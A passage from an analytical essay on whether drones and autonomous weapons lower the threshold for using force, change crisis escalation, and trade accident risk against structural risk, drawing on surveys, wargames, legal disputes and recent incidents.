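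However, the groups were very small, and the 95% confidence intervals for drones (43% to 80%) and bombers (15% to 52%) overlap, though the difference between drones and ground troops is too large for chance alone to explain. The sample also came from air force colleges, whose staff and students may be unusually sceptical of ground raids.

Among the public, the type of force made no significant difference. This differs from Walsh and Schulzke's result, perhaps because Lin-Greenberg's samples were smaller or because his scenario held the chance of an enemy attack constant. In a second public experiment, Lin-Greenberg varied the odds of success and found that people preferred a crewed or ground mission that would probably succeed to a drone mission that would probably fail. Removing the risk to a country's own soldiers therefore does not guarantee public support.

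Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, interviewed advisers to senior American officials, mainly from the Obama administration. Almost all of them said officials valued drones most for their low financial cost, low political risk and low danger to people. One described the reasoning as "Without drones we might not undertake this mission; with drones we can do it." That is the clearest statement in this literature that drones add missions instead of just replacing crewed aircraft, and it comes from someone who watched the decisions being made. But it is one person's recollection, and Schulman warns that the interviews cannot represent policymakers in general.

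In the interviews, advisers praised the time officials spent on the legal case for a drone strike and on the danger to civilians. But they found discussion of the larger choice lacking, such as whether the strikes were working or whether it would be better to do nothing. So officials may examine each strike carefully and still fail to ask whether they would have begun the campaign without drones. CNAS (2018), a follow-up based on interviews with former senior officials, adds that policymakers tend at first to underestimate what drones cost.

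Leaders may also overestimate how much the public minds casualties. Walsh and Schulzke review work by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who found that voters will accept considerable losses if they expect success, but that policymakers widely believe otherwise. James Burk found that public support for the mission in Somalia had already dropped before the battle that killed 18 American soldiers, which writers often blame for turning the public against it. If leaders fear a reaction that voters would not have, drones could affect leaders' decisions while barely changing public opinion.

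### The American drone campaigns

The United States has launched hundreds of strikes with remotely piloted drones since 2002, mostly in Pakistan's tribal areas but also in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. According to Political Violence at Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?*, the number rose from about 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama. This increase is not in itself proof that leaders use force more often when no soldiers are at risk.

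Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, instead explain the choice between drones and crewed aircraft by the president's attitude to risk. They analysed the verbs in Bush's and Obama's statements during the Afghanistan war from 2001 to 2013 to estimate how willing each was to take risks. In their account, Obama avoided risk and so relied on drones, whereas Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft. Their explanation covers which weapon a president chooses once he wants a strike, but it offers little evidence about whether he would have wanted fewer strikes without drones.

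With only two presidents to compare, it is also hard to separate their characters from their circumstances. Obama inherited a larger drone fleet than Bush had for most of his presidency, because the Pentagon was slow to invest in drones at first. He also inherited unpopular ground wars. A cautious president who takes over a war might use drones to reduce the danger to soldiers already in the field, in which case drone strikes would increase while the total use of force fell.

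Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied a longer record, covering American military operations from 1989 to 2021. They found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more technologically advanced forces, which expose fewer soldiers to danger and give civilians more control. This fits the idea that leaders choose weapons partly to protect themselves politically. But the record includes only operations that took place, not those that presidents considered and rejected. To learn whether safer weapons lead to more operations, researchers would also need to know how often presidents rejected operations, and whether they did so less often as the technology improved.

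In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) says there is an emerging consensus that drones make states more willing to start conflicts. He cites Macdonald and Schneider, Schulman, and Walsh and Schulzke for the claim that presidents, officials and the public prefer drones to crewed aircraft. This overstates the result of Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen experiment, in which drones got no more support than crewed aircraft. The best evidence that drones lead to additional attacks comes from Lin-Greenberg's own experiment with officers and the recollections of advisers in Schulman's study.

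### When an operation does not count as "hostilities"

Low risk can also reduce a leader's legal difficulties. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 US law, requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after about 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. The law does not define "hostilities".

The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that American operations did not amount to hostilities. American forces mostly supported their allies, with no troops on the ground and little danger of casualties, although remotely piloted drones still carried out strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading of the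 law before the Senate, and the campaign continued past the deadline without congressional approval.

The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. The strikes began in September and continued after the 60 days ran out. As that deadline approached, officials said the strikes were not hostilities under the law because drones had carried out most of them, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

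On this reading, the safer its own forces are, the longer a government can fight without a vote. The argument does not require new kinds of weapons, since it could also apply to crewed aircraft flying beyond an enemy's reach. Walsh and Schulzke similarly argue that public opinion depends on whether the enemy can hit back, not on whether there is a pilot on board. Against an opponent with good air defences, the legal argument would be much harder to make for crewed aircraft, but it could still be made for uncrewed ones.

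Both administrations relied on the argument after they had begun to use force, when the deadline was close or had already passed. These cases are therefore better evidence that low risk makes an operation easier to continue than that it makes one easier to start. A president who knows the argument is available may also start operations more readily, but neither case shows this.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* argues that the War Powers Resolution's reporting duty might not apply if a future president could send robots from American soil without deploying any personnel abroad, because Congress wrote it with human troops in mind. The article also notes that the Resolution already has a gap, since it covers the armed forces but does not mention the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown its own armed drones.

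### Do more wars begin?

The evidence is weakest on this question. The number of strikes is a poor measure of the number of wars, and the American campaigns mostly targeted armed groups in countries where the United States was already fighting or had some degree of local consent.

Between states, drones do seem to encourage intrusions. Lin-Greenberg describes how Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside its airspace in June 2017, one of several such flights that year. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely sent them over Pakistan, so he suggests that drones may have allowed flights that Iran would not otherwise have made. These were reconnaissance missions, however, and an intrusion is a long way short of a war. (How a government reacts when it loses such a drone is a separate matter.)

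More recent cases do not give a clear answer either. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. In the same month, Estonia reported that three crewed Russian fighters had violated its airspace, so Russia was apparently willing to enter NATO airspace with pilots on board too. India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones at each other in May 2025, but that conflict followed a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and India's opening attack included missiles and bombs from crewed jets. American crews also flew combat missions in the 2026 war with Iran, and their losses included three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait. In these cases, governments used uncrewed weapons in conflicts for which they were also willing to risk pilots.

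More than 80 countries now operate military drones, according to Lin-Greenberg, so researchers can compare countries that have armed drones with those that don't. The main obstacle is selection, because governments that expect to fight have more reason to buy armed drones. Suppose 20 countries have armed drones, 16 of them in active disputes, and 60 countries don't, 12 of them in active disputes. If half of the countries in disputes go to war within five years, none of the others do, and drones have no effect, then 8 of the 20 drone owners (40%) will go to war, compared with 6 of the other 60 (10%). A simple comparison would wrongly suggest that armed drones quadruple the risk.

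Comparing countries with and without drones can also understate the weapons' effect on the use of force. A government might buy drones to fight rebels at home and have no quarrel with its neighbours, or might be so strong that nobody resists its demands. A convincing study would have to compare countries with similar disputes before and after they acquired the weapons, and count threats and concessions as well as wars, because a weak state may give in without a fight.

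### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Replacing a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one protects few additional soldiers, because the pilot was already out of danger. That change alone should make little difference to public approval of using force, judging by the opinion evidence. In the experiments, approval differed most clearly between using drones and using ground troops, so it would probably change most if autonomous vehicles could do the work of infantry, such as clearing buildings or holding territory. Remotely piloted aircraft cannot do that work, so past drone campaigns are weak evidence of what would happen.

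Autonomy could make a larger difference to how often leaders can attack. When Schulman asked advisers what frustrated officials about drones, most immediately said that there were too few. Each aircraft needs people to launch it, fly it, maintain it and interpret its pictures. One estimate in the interviews put the number in the hundreds, so commanders have to ration drones among missions. If software took over the flying and the choice of targets, a government could run many more attacks with the same staff. This would loosen the limit that crew shortages now place on the use of force, although nobody designed that limit as a safeguard.

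Autonomous weapons might also change where governments can fight safely. Most remotely piloted drones are slow and easy to shoot down, so the United States has used them mainly against opponents with weak air defences. Schulman's advisers worried that this experience had led officials to underestimate the risks. An autonomous drone that keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link could attack better-defended countries. If governments then came to see attacks on other states as low-risk, estimates based on the American campaigns against armed groups would understate the effect on war.

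Autonomous weapons may also meet some resistance. People seem to accept many military uses of AI but to be most uneasy about weapons that kill without a human decision. Because they are sensitive to civilian deaths, they would be less supportive if they distrusted a machine's choice of targets. Leaders might share that distrust, or fear the blame for a mistaken attack. Of the surveys described here, only the Russian one covered robotic weapons, so it is hard to say whether this unease would outweigh the appeal of sparing soldiers. It would be useful to repeat Lin-Greenberg's experiment with several hundred officers, add an autonomous weapon to the three types of force, and again let each officer refuse to attack.

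## Once a crisis has begun, do these weapons calm it or widen it?

A government may find it easier to tolerate the loss of an aircraft that had no pilot on board. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint". He accepts that drones lead governments to use force more often, but argues that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate than clashes over crewed aircraft. A government that has lost only a machine has less need to cripple the weapons that destroyed it, and its officials are less angry. His evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, so it applies to autonomous weapons only where the effect comes from the absence of a crew.

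### Seven teams respond to a shootdown

In 2017 Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with 28 people who had military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to seven teams, which played American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shootdown. In the scenario, an American ally has a border dispute with its neighbour. The neighbour's missile destroys an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace, and the wreckage falls in the neighbour's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

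None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes on Katunian targets, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they didn't think they could ignore it. Several participants worried that Katunia would shoot at something more valuable next time, and one team threatened to use force if there was another attack.

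Seven teams are too few for a precise estimate, and Lin-Greenberg does not offer one. Still, the split would be unusual if the type of aircraft made no difference. If the same three teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have given the crewed version to exactly those three only one time in 35, since there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

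The crewed version differed from the drone version in that people were on board and they died. Lin-Greenberg's surveys separate the effects of these two differences. For his 2019 dissertation, 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public read that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Each chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The table shows how many chose one of the two military options, a show of force or the airstrike.

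| What the United States lost | Officers choosing a military response | Public choosing a military response |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% (17 of 21) | 47% (186 of 396) |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% (13 of 19) | 50% (202 of 403) |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% (10 of 19) | 36% (144 of 404) |
| Drone | 37% (7 of 19) | 20% (80 of 406) |

People wanted a harsher response to an attack on a crewed aircraft than to one on a drone, even when the pilot came home safely. Among the public, this difference is too large to be chance. Among the officers, it could be chance because each group had only 19 people, but a later survey of 158 officers found the same difference. Perhaps people see a shot at a crewed aircraft as an attempt to kill, whatever happens to the pilot.

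The wargames may exaggerate how strongly governments react to losing a crew. The participants were planners making recommendations, and they did not have to persuade a president or fear a real war. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon ordered a large show of force but no strikes. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, and President Kennedy also held back. If real leaders often show restraint after losing a crew, drones reduce the danger by less than the three-to-none split among teams suggests.

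### A greater temptation to shoot

The same participants also had to decide how to respond to a Katunian attack aircraft that had entered Dakastan's airspace. It was not answering its radio and was half an hour from an airbase that American forces used. Three teams were told it was a crewed Su-25 jet, and four were told it was a CH-4 attack drone.

The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations: a lost pilot, a broken radio or an attempt to defect. All three sent fighters to escort it away, and two planned to fire warning shots before using more force. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume hostile intent and left out some of these steps. One planned to shoot it down if it came near a base or a town, without discussing the political consequences. The other three first sent fighters to look. After the game, a member of one of the jet teams said that shooting down a drone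 would have been a "non-escalation".

The difference was partly practical. A fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots are useless when nobody is on board to see them. An autonomous aircraft could be even harder to turn back, because there may be no operator to receive a radio warning and its software may not recognise one.

Lin-Greenberg finds that governments react less strongly when they lose drones, but that rivals who expect a mild reaction have less reason not to shoot. Drones could therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common.

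### What governments did when they lost drones

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied having lost an aircraft and did nothing visible in response. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and one of the crew died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy there, deployed a warship with long-range air defences and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

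Comparing the two losses is close to a natural experiment, since the countries, the border and the war were the same. But the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, so some of Moscow's anger may have built up from the first. Russia also could not have denied the second loss as it had denied the first, because the death of an airman is hard to hide. Even after losing the jet, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

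In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and Lin-Greenberg counts the case as restraint. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, counts it as escalation, arguing that Iran fired because nobody was on board and misjudged the reaction, since Trump ordered airstrikes and cancelled them less than an hour before they were due. Both readings fit what happened. The lack of a crew probably made Iran bolder and Trump more cautious, though only after he had ordered the airstrikes.

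Other incidents have led to less escalation. In Air Force Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), Lin-Greenberg describes how Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012, after which the United States protested and began escorting its drones with F-22 fighters. In 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper over the Black Sea after trying to dump fuel on it. The Forge presents this as another case of escalation, but the United States did not retaliate with force.

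The Forge's best example is from February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent jets to bomb the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, an F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Although Iran had lost the drone, Israel was the side that escalated, because it regarded the armed intrusion as an attack. The fighting became much more intense after Israel lost a crewed aircraft.

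More recent incidents fit this pattern fairly well. Russia did not retaliate after NATO shot down some of its drones over Poland in September 2025. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* contrasts NATO's readiness to shoot at drones with its response to Russian jets over Estonia that month, which it intercepted but did not try to shoot down. The diplomatic reactions were more alike than the military ones, since Poland and Estonia both called for formal consultations among the NATO allies. Estonia also expelled a Russian diplomat.

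In early February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the carrier Abraham Lincoln. American and Iranian negotiators met as planned later that week, but handling the incident quietly did not remove the causes of war, and the two countries were fighting before the end of the month.

Governments' restraint after losing drones is also weak evidence of how they react when drones kill people. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. Washington cared about the soldiers' deaths, not whether the attacking aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg's shootdown scenario used an unarmed drone, so it provides the least evidence about the armed autonomous weapons that worry people most.

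### An escalating game at RAND

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a RAND wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had many autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the game move by move.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to work fully automatically. China only watched. Its AI adviser then recommended blockading one Japanese port with one destroyer. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

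China next tried to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt for Chinese submarines, and China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. The allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired a mass of missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on China's carriers.

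The allies mostly left decisions to people and put machines in danger. RAND judged this less escalatory because people can reconsider and losing a machine is easier to accept than losing a person. China relied more on machines to decide but still had people in its submarines, a combination RAND considered the most dangerous. However, the allies' caution left China to decide when the fighting would intensify.

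RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Misunderstanding seems at least as important in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account. The Americans misread a blockade that a machine had suggested, China apparently thought that attacks on empty ships and aircraft carried little risk, and the allies chose to sink the submarine. The automatic missile defences, the fastest systems mentioned, provoked no reaction.

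RAND's game is weaker evidence about causes than Lin-Greenberg's. RAND describes the study as exploratory, and it ran no matching game without autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether the same players would have escalated anyway. Players also had to imagine how the machines would behave. The game's main value is that it follows a crisis through many moves, whereas Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a single loss. He accepts that repeated attacks on drones might eventually provoke a harsher response, as happened in RAND's game.

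### How a "flash war" might start

An article in Defense One (2015) warned that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other in a feedback loop and start a "flash war" before people could stop them. One of its comparisons was to two Amazon booksellers who in 2011 used software to price the same textbook on flies. One program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Both programs were following their instructions, but each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

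Suppose two fleets of autonomous drones are patrolling a disputed border, and one drone mistakes a rival's manoeuvre for an attack and fires. Both fleets have orders to defend themselves, and on average they fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive. If each reply takes 20 seconds, the ninth reply comes after three minutes and consists of about 38 shots. The fifteenth comes after five minutes and consists of more than 400, so an officer who needs five minutes to learn what is happening and reach a superior would be too late to prevent it.

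The exchange grows because the orders have each side fire more shots than it receives. If each side fired only 0.8 shots for every shot it received, the exchange would die out after about five shots in all, however fast the drones were. Speed determines how large a growing exchange gets before somebody can stop it. With one reply an hour, commanders would have nine hours to intervene before the 38-shot reply.

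The drones would also run out of missiles. A "flash war" would therefore probably need either a very large network of other weapons with permission to attack or a decision by leaders to keep fighting once they learned of the losses. The second seems more realistic, and it depends on how leaders react to losses. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that they might stop if the clash had destroyed only drones, but they might not if it had sunk a ship with a crew of 300.

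Automatic weapons can feed such a loop only if they can attack the enemy's launchers, aircraft or ships without human approval. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles doesn't attack whoever launched them, so the other side's machines have nothing to respond to. Defense One described the danger as especially acute in cyber conflict, where software could identify the apparent source of an attack and strike back at once.

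The other usual comparison is with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. According to the American regulators' joint report, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

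The crash shows that programs can combine to produce a result that none of their owners wanted, and that a brief pause can end such a loop. The exchange's software stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, but most soon recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades.

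War lacks most of these protections. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can halt trading in a stock that moves too fast, but battlefields have no such mechanism. No authority can switch off two enemy fleets, or undo a sinking the way an exchange can cancel a trade. Falling prices also attracted buyers looking for a bargain, but in battle the only comparable force for calm is leaders' fear of a larger war.

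In other ways, the comparison overstates the danger. Trading programs have countless chances to interact badly because they meet in the same market every second, whereas opposing weapons meet rarely, and armed forces can keep them apart or withhold permission to fire. But frightened governments might give up that caution. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they doubt that their own weapons would survive a first strike.

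No flash war is known to have occurred. This is mildly reassuring about today's defensive systems, but it is weak evidence about large opposing fleets of autonomous weapons, because no two countries are known to have put such fleets in contact.

### Could a malfunction start a war?

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival. Pakistan's military said it tracked the missile for less than seven minutes before it crashed near Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres inside the country. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. India waited two days before it publicly blamed a malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

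Luck was much of the reason the incident did not escalate. The missile could have killed many people if it had carried a warhead or landed in a crowded place, and India's delay did little to help Pakistan work out what had happened. But the two countries were not in a crisis that week, and a single unarmed missile made no sense as an attack.

The probability that a missile was launched by accident depends on when it arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a stray launch is 1 in 1,000 in any week, and that the chance of a deliberate one-missile attack is 1 in 100,000 in a calm week. A missile that arrives in a calm week then has a 99% chance of being an accident. If the chance of a deliberate attack rises to 1 in 100 per week during a crisis, the same missile has only a 9% chance of being an accident, even though accidents are no rarer. A government could therefore be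 reasoning correctly if it reacted calmly in the first case and prepared for war in the second.

Good information can keep an accident from escalating even when tension is high. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village near Ukraine on a day of heavy Russian strikes. Early reports blamed Russia, which could have drawn NATO into the war. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

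Governments may also accept a doubtful explanation because it suits them. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia called it a technical malfunction, and the British defence secretary publicly accepted this, which spared both governments a confrontation that neither wanted. The BBC reported a year later that the pilot had fired on purpose because he mistakenly thought his ground controller had given him permission.

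After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iranian leaders rejected the American explanation and insisted the attack was deliberate. The Forge cites this insistence as evidence that errors involving automated systems escalate conflicts. The shootdown certainly left lasting hostility, but Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq less than three weeks later, so it did not widen that war.

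*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese maritime militia vessels near Taiwan. In the second half, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed some of the militia. The teams' advice then depended on whether they had been told that China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Teams that had chosen aggressive options before the misfire chose them again 94% of the time, and 65% of those that had chosen de-escalatory options switched to aggressive ones.

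Every team experienced the misfire, so these figures cannot show that it caused the aggression. The game also tested only the side whose weapon had failed. Whether an accident starts a war depends mainly on how the victims respond, and the researchers had written China's response in advance. Still, the experts' sensitivity to that response suggests that even the side at fault is influenced by whether its opponent seems to want a way out.

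Autonomous weapons would change some of the conditions that have so far kept accidents from escalating. A shared software flaw could cause several mistaken attacks at once, and five simultaneous strikes look much less like an accident than one does. The owner might take days to find the fault, and might not want to show a rival the code that would prove it. A government that had attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction, so the claim alone proves little. Fearon identified the same problem with announcements of resolve. But if everyone knew that these weapons often failed, an honest claim would be easier to believe.

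### More incidents, each less dangerous

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make the use of force more frequent but each use less likely to grow into a wider war. Whether the world becomes safer depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a government would fly ten risky missions a year with crews, each with a 5% chance of starting a wider fight. It could expect 0.5 wider fights a year. With drones it flies 40 missions, and can expect 0.4 wider fights a year if the chance per mission falls to 1%, or 0.8 if it falls only to 2%. Nobody has measured the extra missions or the lower risk well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. Lin-Greenberg's experiments compare a drone with a crewed aircraft on the same mission, so they leave out the missions that would not have happened without drones.

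Cold War strategists described a similar trade-off, the "stability–instability paradox", which Glenn Snyder set out in 1961. They argued that nuclear weapons make rivals less likely to fight an all-out war and therefore more willing to risk small ones. Drones may have a comparable effect at a lower level. Lin-Greenberg says they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving governments options between a protest and an airstrike. Governments can stop there or escalate further. In May 2025 India and Pakistan moved from drone attacks to missile attacks on each other's air bases, then agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

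Replacing remotely piloted drones with autonomous ones would probably increase the number of missions, since fewer trained crews would be needed. Losing an autonomous aircraft should be as easy to accept as losing a remotely piloted one, because nobody dies in either case. But the people killed in its attacks would matter as much to their government as if a pilot had fired. Autonomous weapons are therefore most likely to keep a clash limited when they fight other machines, far from people. In RAND's wargame, the clash stayed limited until the allies sank a crewed submarine.

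## Does reducing one risk increase the other?

If engineers make an autonomous weapon less likely to attack the wrong target, commanders and politicians have one less reason to limit its use. They may use it more often, and the extra use may do more harm than the engineers prevented. Structural risk can also increase accident risk. A government that fears a rival's new weapons may rush its own into service without testing them properly, which may lead to mistaken attacks.

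### How much extra use cancels a safer weapon?

Total harm is the number of operations multiplied by the average harm in each. If a better weapon cuts the average harm per operation by a share *s*, total harm stays the same when the number of operations rises by a share of *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Cut in harm per operation | Rise in operations that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
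| 90% | 900% |

The top row matters most for accident risk, because malfunctions may cause only a small part of the harm. A weapon that works perfectly still kills its intended targets, and the law permits some attacks that a commander expects to kill civilians as well. If malfunctions cause 10% of the harm, eliminating them cuts harm by 10%, and an 11% rise in operations cancels that cut. If they cause half of the harm, operations would have to double to cancel it. Nobody knows the real share for any autonomous weapon, but it will be higher if one counts only civilian deaths than if one also counts soldiers.

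The formula assumes that the extra operations do as much harm as the others. If commanders add only minor strikes that do half as much harm, the number of operations has to rise by 22% to cancel the 10% cut. An extra operation that starts a war could do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are referring to extra wars when they argue that the danger grows as the weapons improve.

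A safer weapon can reduce total harm even if it is used more. If a weapon does half as much harm per operation and commanders respond by running 40% more operations, total harm still falls to 70% of what it was. So the evidence has to show how much use increases.

### Has precision led to more strikes?

The most striking recent figures are for software that helps people choose targets, not for autonomous weapons. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Israel had made a similar change earlier, and its military went from identifying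 10 targets in ten days to identifying 100, according to Jerusalem Post reporting cited by The Cipher Brief.

Finding targets had been a bottleneck. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his staff left much of their intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. Faster analysis would produce more targets even if the software were no more accurate than the analysts, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of accuracy. They also don't show that the United States struck more targets in Iran than it otherwise would have, since it might have hit the same 13,000 over several months.

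The Patriot case of 2003 shows the effect of reliability on use more clearly. The air force restricted the batteries' authority to fire because of a known fault, and a repair would presumably have restored that authority. But Patriots shoot down incoming missiles, so more use of a reliable battery could have saved lives. The worry about extra use applies mainly to weapons that can attack someone else's territory.

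In *The Moral Hazard of Bloodless Air Battles*, Cook, of the Australian Defence Force, argues that uncrewed long-range weapons lower the barrier to entering a conflict. Cook sees a trend in the short conflicts of 2025 that countries fought mainly with such weapons. In one of them, between India and Pakistan in May, neither side's crewed aircraft crossed the border. The argument rests on conflicts that happened, so it cannot show that governments with cruder weapons would have held back.

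The usual reply is that accurate weapons replace worse ones. A commander fires one guided missile instead of a salvo of unguided rockets, and the people living near the target are safer. *Why Are Wars Less Deadly?* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that better aviation and targeting have reduced battlefield deaths by making limited operations possible, though these often damage infrastructure. That supports the reply only in part, because the limited operations may include some that nobody would have launched with cruder weapons. The thesis also notes that such operations are hard to count, because many datasets use battlefield deaths to decide what counts as an armed conflict. If precise weapons keep deaths below the threshold, the datasets omit the conflict, and the number of conflicts can appear to fall while it is rising.

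The best numbers on whether drone attacks replace crewed attacks or add to them come from Lin-Greenberg's small experiment with American officers. Roughly half of the drone attacks in it were additional, but he varied the danger to the crew, not the accuracy of the weapon. If real decisions followed the same pattern, a drone attack would have to do half as much harm as a bomber attack to keep total harm the same. In his other experiment, the public preferred missions that would probably succeed, which suggests that reliability also increases public approval.

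Replacement seems more likely in a war for survival, when an army is already firing nearly everything it has, than in a campaign of optional strikes that officials approve one at a time. It may also depend on the government. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* describes how Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets when they flew under American targeting rules against Islamic State. It argues that this restraint lasts only while such partners depend on the coalition. If this is right, the same accurate bomb can do quite different amounts of harm depending on who uses it, and no single figure for *s* would fit every buyer.

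### Why a race can make weapons less safe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped prevent the fatal Uber crash of 2018, but they trace much of the danger to career pressure on the engineers and market pressure on the company. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure with rules that bind every competitor. No comparable authority can bind rival armed forces, and Bob Work thought that an adversary operating at machine speed could push the United States into adopting autonomous weapons.

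An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap two governments that both care about safety. Each can test a new weapon fully or hurry it into service. Hurrying causes accidents that lower a government's payoff by 3. A government that hurries while its rival tests also gains 5 from its lead, and the rival loses 5.

| | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Result for a government that tests | 0 | −5 |
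| Result for a government that hurries | 2 | −3 |

Hurrying is better in both columns, so both governments hurry and end up at −3, with more accidents and no lead. Both would have done better if both had tested. If accidents subtracted 6 instead of 3, testing would be better in both columns and both governments would test. The outcome therefore depends largely on how much weight leaders give accidents, and they may give little when the victims are foreign civilians whose deaths nobody investigates.

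Rushing a weapon into service may not produce a lead over rivals. War on the Rocks argues that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. If so, good testing is part of getting a weapon into real use, and skipping it brings less advantage than it seems to.

American officials nonetheless reason much as Work expected. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026, under which adversaries' advances in AI "may require" the US military to adopt completely autonomous systems. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that its directive on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could do. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports his testimony and a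 request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. The retired general Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to take people out of the decision to fire. He may be right, but officials' beliefs about their rivals would put the same pressure on Washington even if he were wrong.

### Testing and approvals at the Pentagon since 2025

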